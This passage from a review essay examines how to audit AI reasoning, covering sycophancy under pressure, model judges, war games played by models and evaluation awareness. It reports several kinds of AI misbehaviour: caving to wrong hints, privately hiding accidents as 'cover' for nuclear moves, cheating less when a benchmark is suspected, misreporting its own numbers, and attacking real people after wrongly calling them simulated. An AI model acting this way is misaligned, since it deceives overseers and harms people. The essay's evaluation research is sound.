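Chang and Geng gave six models 500 school word problems each, with a confident but wrong hint added. Accuracy dropped by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points. In one trace, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B added 20 and 25 to get 45, then gave the total as 50 to agree with the user. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer to 45. In one explanation of the port analysis, the model does much the same thing, working out 13% but reporting an insurer's 25%. An auditor needs no outside knowledge to catch this kind of contradiction.

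After criticism from a firm auditor, accuracy rose again by 2.6 to 6.4 points, depending on the model. Those gains imply 124 more right answers across the six models. But Chang and Geng also count the answers that changed under the firm auditor: 46 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong, a net gain of only 14. The two totals can't describe the same set of answers, so it's hard to know how much the audit helped.

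#### Cause and effect

Each causal question was a short case containing a trap. After answering, the models faced pressure, such as a remark that an expert disagreed. They abandoned correct answers 30.1% of the time on these questions, compared with 2.1% in mathematics. Chang and Geng conclude that models become more fragile as reasoning gets harder.

The causal and mathematics results are not fully comparable. The models initially answered only 33% to 52% of the causal questions correctly, so some of the correct answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses. The form of pressure also differed. Still, in a separate count, models gave up correct causal answers 19.3% of the time even when the critic was polite, about nine times the rate in mathematics. Scenario analysis contains many causal claims, and an analyst who disputes a sound one has a fair chance of talking the model out of it.

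The auditor, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, was good at noticing that something was wrong but often misidentified the problem:

| Flaw | What it means | Real cases it named | Share of its labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | A third factor drives both things | 92.4% | 86.1% |
| Selection bias | The sample leaves out relevant cases | 89.8% | 33.3% |
| Goodhart's law | People game the measure | 87.6% | 22.0% |
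| Collider | Selecting on a shared effect creates a false link | 83.6% | 45.2% |
| Feedback loop | The effect acts back on the cause | 81.2% | 14.5% |

About six in seven of the auditor's reports of a feedback loop were wrong. These false alarms waste time, and they may also lead a model to try to repair the wrong flaw and leave the real one in place. Models left roughly half of the detected errors uncorrected. GPT-4o sometimes wrote that its earlier reasoning was flawed, then gave the same answer again.

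The most demanding version of the audit named the flaw and had the model draw a diagram of causes before answering. It raised Llama's accuracy by 9.7 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8.0, while the other three models barely changed or got slightly worse. Chang and Geng report a sample of 1,000 cases, but every accuracy and gain they list for this test corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 226, the sample size in their test of tone. If the sample was actually 226, the two large gains amount to 22 and 18 more correct answers. The gains are probably still real, but the published margins of error would be too narrow.

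#### A stronger judge

Chang and Geng then had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, mark the same responses. The table gives the number of answers that criticism corrected minus the number it spoiled:

| Audited model | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
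| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

With the weaker judge, criticism appears to help four of the five models, but with the stronger judge, GPT-5.2, it helps only Llama. Chang and Geng take GPT-5.2 to be right and warn that a weak judge gives false assurance. That is plausible, but they don't report having people mark a sample, which would have settled which judge was right. An organisation that relies on one model judge should at least find out how much its results change with another.

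#### The tone of the criticism

On causal questions, models corrected 30.7% of their wrong answers when the auditor was stern and 25.2% when it was polite. But they also abandoned more of their right answers under the stern auditor, 28.8% compared with 19.3%, and overall the stern tone produced slightly worse results. GPT-3.5 abandoned 14.8 percentage points more of its right answers when the auditor was stern and corrected no more of its wrong ones.

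In mathematics the stern auditor did better, turning 32 correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 88 for the polite auditor. Tone may not be the reason, because in the published examples the polite auditor repeats the user's wrong hint, while the stern one points to a contradiction in the working. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly found that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite auditor asked whether the hint of $11,403 meant that they had missed a setup fee, and the model invented one. For the port tree, "your branches add up to 13.2%, but you report 25%" is therefore a better challenge than "could 25% be too high?"

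#### The cases that resisted

In 51 causal cases, none of the five models recovered under any version of the audit. Chang and Geng see these cases as showing an upper limit on what checking the reasoning can achieve, since an orderly, consistent trace can contain the same bias as its conclusion. This limit would be serious for scenario analysis, where a model can assume that all strikes are long and then reason from that assumption without making a logical error.

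Not all of the 51 catalogued cases show an orderly argument leading to a wrong conclusion. Eight had no usable trace to audit. In at least two, the model reached the correct verdict, but the auditor failed it for not naming the confounding factor. Others describe a randomised trial, which is strong evidence, but the model lost marks for also mentioning historical trends.

All the audited models were old when the paper appeared, and some date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models may resist pressure much better or fail in other ways, so auditors can't assume these rates apply to them. The need to check the judge and word criticism carefully is more likely to still apply.

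### Judging work that has no answer key

Chang and Geng could compare the audit's results with known answers. Most scenario analyses have no known answers when the client needs them, so the nearest comparison is with expert judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

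With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 of 20 attempts. Fable 5 was therefore barely above chance, and the other 18 models scored within that range.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that partly explain the poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but they tested this on only 18 pairs. A model judge might similarly favour a port analysis that closely follows the client's question over one that points out a mistake in the question.

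*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) deals with the order problem by asking every question in both orders and counting an answer only if it is right both times. An auditor comparing two versions of a scenario tree can easily do the same.

Expert judgment is also an unreliable standard. Ten researchers rated the proposals, and before discussion they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% for judgments they held with strong confidence after discussing the proposal with a colleague. In the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work elsewhere, 21% from different priorities, and 17% from one person misreading the proposal. The 77% also depends on keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores.

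A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The criticism is fair, and Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. But four other models tested at several settings did not improve consistently. *TASTE* also measures agreement with experts about which proposal is better, which is a different skill from finding a particular flaw.

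*SoundnessBench* (2026) comes closer to an audit. Ho, Liu and colleagues tested whether 12 leading models can judge the soundness of the methods in 1,099 real research proposals. The models showed a persistent optimism bias, which is a problem for auditing because an optimistic judge errs mostly by missing flaws.

### When the judge shares the analyst's assumptions

Hidden assumptions usually go unstated because they seem obvious. Newspapers cover a two-month dock strike far more than a three-day one, so a model trained on news reports may treat long strikes as normal. A second model trained on the same reports will not flag that assumption when it audits the scenario's labour branch. The problem is most extreme when a model audits a copy of itself. Pehlke and Jansen's GPT-5 judge, for instance, gave high marks for scenario design to a GPT-5 pipeline that had skipped the scenario steps.

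The newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues that shows this kind of blind spot unusually clearly. They used two language models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. They trained an "activation oracle" from each, a model that reads another model's internal activity and answers questions about it. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it came from but caught the other model's. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word. The oracles read internal activity rather than arguments, so this is only indirect evidence about judges that read a port tree.

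Models may also be poor judges of their own work for other reasons. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed experiments and then chose among them, and they were worse at judging their proposals than at writing them.

#### Judges from other families

The obvious remedy is a judge from another developer, and the oracle experiment supports it. How much it helps depends on how often the two judges miss the same flaws. Suppose each judge misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, they both miss only 4% of flaws. But if 15% of flaws depend on something neither model ever checks, they both miss slightly more than 15%, so the second judge adds little.

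Models from different companies seem to have a lot in common. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from another model family predicted a model's behaviour almost as well as its own explanations did. In TASTE, the 18 models that failed to beat chance came from eight developers. A judge's favouritism towards its own model family may not explain every lenient verdict, though. In RAudit, GPT-4o's leniency looks more like weak judging than favouritism, because its marks were more favourable than GPT-5.2's by 32 answers for its own work and by 41 for Claude's.

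Even a judge that doesn't share the analyst's assumptions can be a poor check, because the analyst model may be good at writing what the judge rates highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but it is a reason not to have a model keep rewriting its port analysis until a judge approves it.

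#### Human review

Human reviewers may know things that no model used, such as what dockworkers are saying this month. But TASTE suggests that one quick reading by one expert is of little value. A better procedure, based on its design, is to have two reviewers list flaws separately, discuss their differences, and then record how confident they are in each flaw. They should write their lists before reading the model judge's report, or they may check only the parts it covers.

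Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. If one reviewer finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they have found 14, which leaves about one. The estimate assumes that a flaw found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Reviewers with the same background will find more of the same flaws, so the estimated total will be too low, and it could be far too low for two model judges with similar training.

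#### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure a judge's miss rate is to give it analyses with deliberate errors. An organisation could take 20 scenario trees that its specialists consider sound, delete an important cause from each, and count how many deletions the judge detects. Mixing in untouched trees would also measure false alarms.

The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. A judge that catches every wrong total may still miss every missing branch, so the organisation needs a separate detection rate for each type of error. People who know ports should choose which causes to delete, because a model would tend to choose causes that models already generate. Even then, the test can't include a cause that nobody involved has considered.

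Suppose the judge misses 5 of the 20 deletions. Its estimated miss rate is 25%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 20% of complete trees, and that half of the organisation's real trees lack an important cause. If it flags nothing in a new tree, the chance that an important cause is missing falls from 50% to 24%. If the true miss rate is 50%, the chance falls only to 38%.

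## What war games played by models show about stated reasons and choices

Even a judge that catches every planted error examines only what a model wrote. In a crisis game, the model also has to act on its analysis. It assesses a situation, forecasts what a rival will do and makes a move. Software logs each stage, so an auditor can compare the model's written reasoning with its move and with what the rival did next.

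*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a tournament of war games between language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The models wrote about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or roughly 1,200 words per player per turn.

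### How a turn works

Each turn has a fixed order:

1. Reflection: the model assesses the crisis, the rival's credibility and the quality of its own judgment.
2. Forecast: it reads its reflection and predicts the rival's next move, with high, medium or low confidence.
3. Signal: it declares what it intends to do.
4. Action: it privately chooses a move, which need not match the signal.

Both players move at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal until the next turn. They choose from 30 options that range from complete surrender, through diplomatic protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option has a value between −95 and 1000, which the models never see. The side whose option has the higher value gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game outright.

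The model also has to write a statement reconciling its action with its forecast. If its action is less aggressive than the one it forecasts for the rival, it has to explain why that is wise. Otherwise, it has to justify the risk. The format doesn't require it to explain why its action differs from its signal, so an auditor looking for the reason for a bluff has to rely on the model's private rationale, which may not mention it.

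Payne argues that the fixed order guards against reasons invented after the fact, because the model writes its reflection and forecast before it chooses. The text does come before the choice, but the experiments with probes showed that a model can favour an answer before it writes anything. The private rationale is even weaker evidence of why the model chose as it did, because the model produces it in the same step as the choice.

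### Signals and actions

The models usually did roughly what they had signalled:

| Model | Action matched signal | Action more aggressive | Action less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

Payne interprets Claude's record as a cunning strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it at high stakes. At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had signaled.

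Some of that pattern may come from the measurement. In the overall figures, a signal and an action match if they are within 50 points, but the options are much closer together at the bottom of the scale than at the top. A model that signals the recall of an ambassador (10) and then sends troops across the border (50) therefore counts as a match. At the nuclear end, neighbouring options are mostly 100 points or more apart, so nearly any deviation counts as a mismatch. Sorting turns by how aggressive the action was also tends to put turns that overshot their signals in the top group, even if the model overshoots and undershoots equally often.

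The written evidence of intent is also weak. To show that Claude acknowledged the strategy, Payne quotes a turn on which it signalled 175 and chose 850. Claude wrote that it was "escalating significantly above my predicted opponent action" because its position was catastrophic. But Claude was required to compare its action with its forecast, and this sentence does so without mentioning the signal. Claude may well have meant to deceive, but an auditor couldn't establish that from this passage.

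The models' handling of accidents is clearer evidence of concealment. The software sometimes replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one and told only that model. The prompt suggested that the model consider telling its rival, but no model ever disclosed an accident. Claude wrote privately that one such accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. An auditor who had only the public statements would not have known about the accidents or Claude's private reasoning.

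### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with one, it won six of eight. Its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning) with one. If the six wins had been spread at random across the twelve games, all six would have fallen in games with a deadline only about 3% of the time.

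The deadline may not be the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. In one, according to the prompt, success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, where a leader faces overthrow, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but thinks each model's behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was responsible.

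The best evidence for that is a scenario about mining rights, whose prompt doesn't mention nuclear weapons and so didn't push the model towards them. Whoever holds more territory after turn 15 wins the entire concession. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind, that no later turn remained and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. It also won the other game with this scenario, but two games are very little evidence.

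An audit of only the open-ended games would have missed GPT-5.2's nuclear escalation in the other games. Its reasoning in the open-ended games showed careful restraint over many pages, and in one it gave its objective as preserving its alliances while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". That reasoning may have been sincere, but the restraint seems to have depended on a hidden assumption that there would always be another turn. An auditor might have found this assumption with a key assumptions check, by asking what must be true for waiting to be wise, and could have tested it with a counterfactual rerun that included a final turn.

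### Warnings that changed nothing

Several times a model described a danger accurately and then forecast or acted as if it were unlikely:

| Game | What the model wrote | What it then did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against GPT-5.2 | "desperation may override those constraints" on nuclear use | Forecast a demonstration blast | GPT-5.2 threatened cities and won |
| Gemini against GPT-5.2 | The rival's "crying wolf" might mask a real strike | Forecast a nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
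| Claude against itself | "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" | Threatened cities on the same turn | The game went on |

GPT-5.2 did something similar when it was losing. It observed that Claude was interpreting restraint as weakness, and carried on with restraint.

As written, these passages are good analysis. They acknowledge uncertainty, name an alternative and even criticise the writer's own judgment, which is most of what the intelligence community's standards require. An auditor applying those standards would probably have passed all three. A human reader could have acted on the warnings, but they were poor evidence of what the model was about to do.

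The models may still have been rational, because the format requires a single predicted move. If Gemini put the chance of a strike at 30% and a threat at 60%, then "threat" was the right forecast and the warning was also right. With only high, medium or low confidence ratings, an auditor can't tell whether Gemini left the danger out of its forecast or included it and rated it less likely. A probability for each of the main moves would have shown which.

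Payne considers whether the reasoning informed the choices and offers some evidence that it did. For example, Claude wrote that it would threaten a strategic strike but not carry one out, and it never carried one out. But a model that chose its move first and then wrote a reason to fit would show the same agreement. The game allows a stronger test because the software passes each phase's text word for word to the next. A researcher could delete the "crying wolf" warning, or change the forecast from a threat to a strike, and rerun the decision 50 times. If the moves stayed the same, the edited text had no influence on them.

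### The strike that the log got wrong

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. The other two involve the accident rule, and the paper contradicts itself about them.

When a model picks any nuclear-level option, even just announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, the rule gives a 5% to 15% chance that the software will replace it with an option one to three steps higher. If the model's forecast rates the risk of miscalculation as high rather than low, the chance of such an accident triples.

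In one game, on turn 19, GPT-5.2 described its move as several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", but the result was an attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Payne writes in the main text that GPT-5.2 chose a lesser option, the expanded nuclear campaign (725), and that an accident raised it three steps to all-out war (1000). But a footnote to the same quotation says GPT-5.2 chose all-out war while describing it as controlled and limited. Other footnotes also say it chose 1000, and at least one agrees with the main text.

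The main text is probably right, because the game defines the expanded campaign as multiple tactical strikes combined with a threat of strategic ones, which is close to what GPT-5.2 wrote. The difference matters to an auditor because the rationale fairly describes a choice of 725 but would be grossly misleading if the model chose 1000. In that case, it would be the most alarming example in the paper of a stated reason that conceals an action.

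The same confusion affects the claim of deception. A short table presents that turn as the climax of a patient bluff, with GPT-5.2 signalling 725 and acting at 1000. But if GPT-5.2 chose 725, it did what it had signalled. The forecasts also need another look, because in the "crying wolf" game GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) and the accident rule turned that into war. Gemini had forecast a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 did choose a threat, though a more severe one than forecast.

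Game logs should record the chosen action and the executed action in separate fields, with a third field for whatever changed one into the other. Outside games, if a tool rounds the model's probability or an editor softens its wording, the record should likewise keep the original. Otherwise, an auditor may blame the model for a change that software or a colleague made.

### Objections to the game

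The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from those two games. It objects that accidents only made moves more aggressive, that 46 accidents occurred across 18 of the 21 games, and that the paper's charts of model behaviour do not separate them out. It also points out that Payne describes GPT-5.2 as "willing to reach 1000" two paragraphs before explaining that accidents were responsible for its reaching that level.

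The essay is right about all of that, and a fairer rule for accidents would sometimes have made moves milder. But accidents don't explain all of the escalation. GPT-5.2 itself chose 725 and 950, which were already extreme, and Gemini made an extreme move without an accident.

The essay also objects to the most widely reported result, that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. By its count from the paper's charts, even the most aggressive model picked options at or above that level in at most 11% of its actions. Both figures can be true because a game has many turns, and a single such action is enough for the game to count. The 95% also covers every option worth 450 or more, including two threats, at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires anything. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the 95% may slightly overstate actual use.

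Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, respect the study but object to what people infer from it. Both work on war games, which they see as a way to study human judgment under pressure. A game between models yields data about models, and they call it a category error to treat that data as a guide to how human leaders would behave. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve. Governments also overstate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed. There is much less writing about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early.

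Panda and Reddie's first point is a good objection to using the tournament to test theories of human crises, as Payne partly does. It doesn't weaken the study as evidence about models, which is what an auditor wants. Their explanation that the behavior comes from training text is plausible but incomplete. Presumably all three models learned from much the same literature, yet GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear warning. Panda and Reddie also say Payne suggests that training on human feedback makes models prone to escalate. Payne's hypothesis is nearly the opposite, that such training made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overcame the restraint.

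Payne answers the likely objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. Each model kept its own style on both sides, and identical prompts produced very different play. This shows that the setting didn't determine the moves, but it could still have made all three models more aggressive.

The scoring could also have discouraged concessions, because the player who picks the higher option gains territory and a player who concedes usually loses ground on that turn. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but it may only show that the models were trying to win.

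### Other games and a larger benchmark

Earlier studies found some of the same tendencies. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when details of the scenario changed. This comparison with people is valuable because Payne had no human players and calls the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high compared with history. Comparing the models with people playing the same game would be fairer, since those people would also know that no lives were at stake. Also in 2024, Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what models decided.

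Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured this instability on a much larger scale. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force, and gave a short rationale. The software shuffled the options every time.

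All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a fairly consistent model could score this low, since one that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would produce five identical answers on only 44% of prompts. But that model would give at least four identical answers on 84% of prompts, and the real figure was 67%, so the answers to some prompts must have been much less stable.

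On 24% of escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The figure was 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A client who ran one of these prompts once would receive one recommendation with a rationale, and could not tell from that rationale that the next run would recommend the opposite. Consistency also does not guarantee caution. Gemini was the most consistent model but chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

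Changing the country being advised affected the models' choices more than raising the stakes did. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues are right not to call this bias, because countries have different doctrines and the best advice for each may differ. An auditor can still swap the country's name and check whether the model's stated rationale explains the change in its answer.

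Models in the benchmark threatened to use nuclear weapons fairly often but chose to use them in under 2% of escalation answers. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points. The benchmark and Payne's tournament differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the tournament's score, accumulated losses and last turn probably account for much of its nuclear use. The benchmark's single questions with five options have none of these features. Neither format is obviously closer to what an analyst asks for, so a model's restraint in one shouldn't reassure a client who plans to use the other.

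### When the model suspects a test

All of these studies assume that a model reasons about an invented crisis as it would about a real one, but newer models often suspect that they are being tested. A high rate of suspicion during tests doesn't show that a model can tell tests from real tasks, because a model that suspected a test in every task would also have a high rate. A model may also consider the possibility of a test without acting on it.

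Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing how suspicion of a test affects behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and scored whether such suspicion was connected to a concrete choice. They found this connection in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes what the model does, or even in which direction. cheema also points out that a model can suspect a test without saying so in writing. Searching a trace for words like "test" or "simulation" will therefore miss some cases.

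*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures how a model's behaviour changes when the prompt says it is in a benchmark. In an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice tested one environment over a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative.

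The post also shows the risk of relying on a model's text without checking it. At first, peralice went by what Fable 5.2 had written and thought the software that flagged cheating was faulty. In fact, the numbers the model claimed to use differed slightly, but materially, from those in its code.

A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation, with real consequences. During a cybersecurity test that UK AISI ran in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other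 companies gave similar results. An auditor should therefore challenge "this is only a simulation" like any other argument, since it can be a bad argument and may not be the reason for the action.

A model may answer differently when it recognises a game or a test, and scenario analysis is especially exposed to this problem because its questions are hypothetical by design. A prompt about State Alpha and Premier Beta with a turn counter is plainly a game. Payne suggests that the models may have treated nuclear weapons so coolly because they lack human fear, but they may also have recognised a game and played to win. A model that suspected a safety test might instead recommend more restraint than it would to a real client, and its reasoning could look sound in either case.

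An auditor can test for this with the kind of change peralice made. The auditor gives the model the same crisis 50 times as written, 50 times with a line saying the crisis is part of a benchmark, and 50 times with a line saying planners will use the answer next week. If the recommendations differ, the model's advice depends on who appears to be asking. If they don't, the result is less informative, because the model may not have treated either line as true.

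## Do audit trails improve analysts' judgment?

Hundreds of reruns, with every prompt and trace saved, give an auditor a lot of material. These records improve decisions only if someone reads them and then accepts sound answers more readily than unsound ones.

Many people rarely or never read reasoning traces. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) reports a study of 16 students and working professionals who used chatbots for their own purposes more than once a week. Nine of them rarely looked at a model's reasoning, two never did, and only one always did. Intelligence reviewers have a duty to read traces, so they may read them more often, at least when they have no deadline.

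### What a trace does to the reader's trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when people read a trace but can't easily check the answer themselves. They showed 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged an answer correctly. The five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answer:

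| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The last column measures how well trust tracked accuracy. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative", but their own figures are more favorable. People who read a trace accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The trace did fail as a warning, since they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People who read arguments for and against accepted the smallest share of wrong ones, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point gap could easily be chance.

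Participants' sense of whether a trace was helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct. They apparently had fair reason to doubt an answer when its trace was confusing, but little reason to trust one because its trace was clear.

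*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. It also found that rewording explanations to reflect the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, and the explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But if the explanations were mostly right, the volunteers could have improved just by following them. That wouldn't show that explanations help when the model is wrong, which an audit trail has to do.

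#### The flaws that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted specific flaws in a model's reasoning about moral scenarios. Each of 800 people saw one picture, one scenario and one piece of reasoning, and reported whether the reasoning contained an error:

| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| A needed premise removed | 39.4% |
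| A contradiction added | 69.0% |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% |

The port tree's assumption about how long strikes last is a missing premise, a kind of flaw that 39% of readers caught. That figure may be too high, because some readers report errors in anything. Park and colleagues also found that missing premises were the most common flaw in the reasoning that models produce unprompted.

Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" cut the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but did not change how much readers said they trusted the model. An organisation could use software to tone down such phrases before a reviewer sees the text, and keep the original in the log. The participants were online workers who each gave one quick judgment, and a trained reviewer who expects errors would probably find more of them.

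#### When the model writes more

More reasoning may not make a model more reliable. NSPDI's *Testing Time* (2025), from the University of Virginia, assesses how 13 models handle time series (measurements taken in sequence). It reports that models given more time to reason often made more convoluted and less reliable judgments. Language-only models did worst, and models that could also process images did best.

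These results are a reason not to give an analysis credit for length, but they don't show that a longer port analysis would be worse. The tests covered recognising, distinguishing and describing patterns in data, which is quite different from predicting what a union will do, and the models are now more than a year old. A client can check whether longer reasoning helps by running a batch of questions with known outcomes at two reasoning settings and comparing the scores.

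### Showing the reasoning as a tree

*Interactive Reasoning* describes Hippo, a program that displays a reasoning trace as an editable tree. GPT-4o sorts a trace from DeepSeek-R1 into topics and branches, then marks places where the user's input would be useful, such as a budget the model has assumed. Hippo prompts the user for that input. The user can also edit, add or delete branches, and the model writes a new answer from the revised reasoning.

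The 16 participants tried Hippo and a plain-text version that they could also edit. On a seven-point scale, they rated their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.25 on average with Hippo and 4.69 with plain text. That is promising for anyone looking for hidden assumptions, but it relies on self-ratings. The participants discussed personal dilemmas with no right answer, so the study could not measure whether they made better decisions. Seven participants became more cautious about the final answer and seven became less cautious.

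Participants rarely changed a branch unless Hippo showed them a question, so the questions may have mattered more than the tree. One participant said of the plain-text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Hippo's questions are mainly about the user's circumstances and preferences. In the port case, they might well cover what the client counts as a closure, but they could easily leave out how long strikes last.

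Four experiments measured accuracy, with conflicting results. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people look for errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. People who saw the steps as an interactive graph detected 85.6% of errors, compared with 73.5% for those who saw plain text, and were about seven seconds faster per question. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained an error, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

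*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) measured false alarms as well as errors found. Fifty people, recruited through university classes, reviewed GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. With ordinary step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct traces. With the most popular format, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of correct traces. Each percentage comes from roughly 25 judgments, so the difference in false alarms may be as small as two false alarms versus five, but the difference in errors located is too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

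*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes a third experiment, which tested traces made of linked, self-contained steps. These traces were three times as long as ordinary ones, but the 80 participants found them more useful and easier to use. People who saw them judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw ordinary traces. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment did not show that the longer traces improved judgment.

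The largest of the four studies suggests that the best way to display a rationale depends on the task. In *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 204 people answered puzzles, read a model's rationale and could then revise their answers. The rationale appeared either as text or as a graph of supporting and opposing arguments with the same content. On hard verbal puzzles, people shown graphs followed wrong rationales 20 percentage points less often than people shown text. On visual puzzles, graphs made people 23 points less likely to correct the model's errors. People were nonetheless more satisfied with text on the hard verbal puzzles and with graphs on the visual ones.

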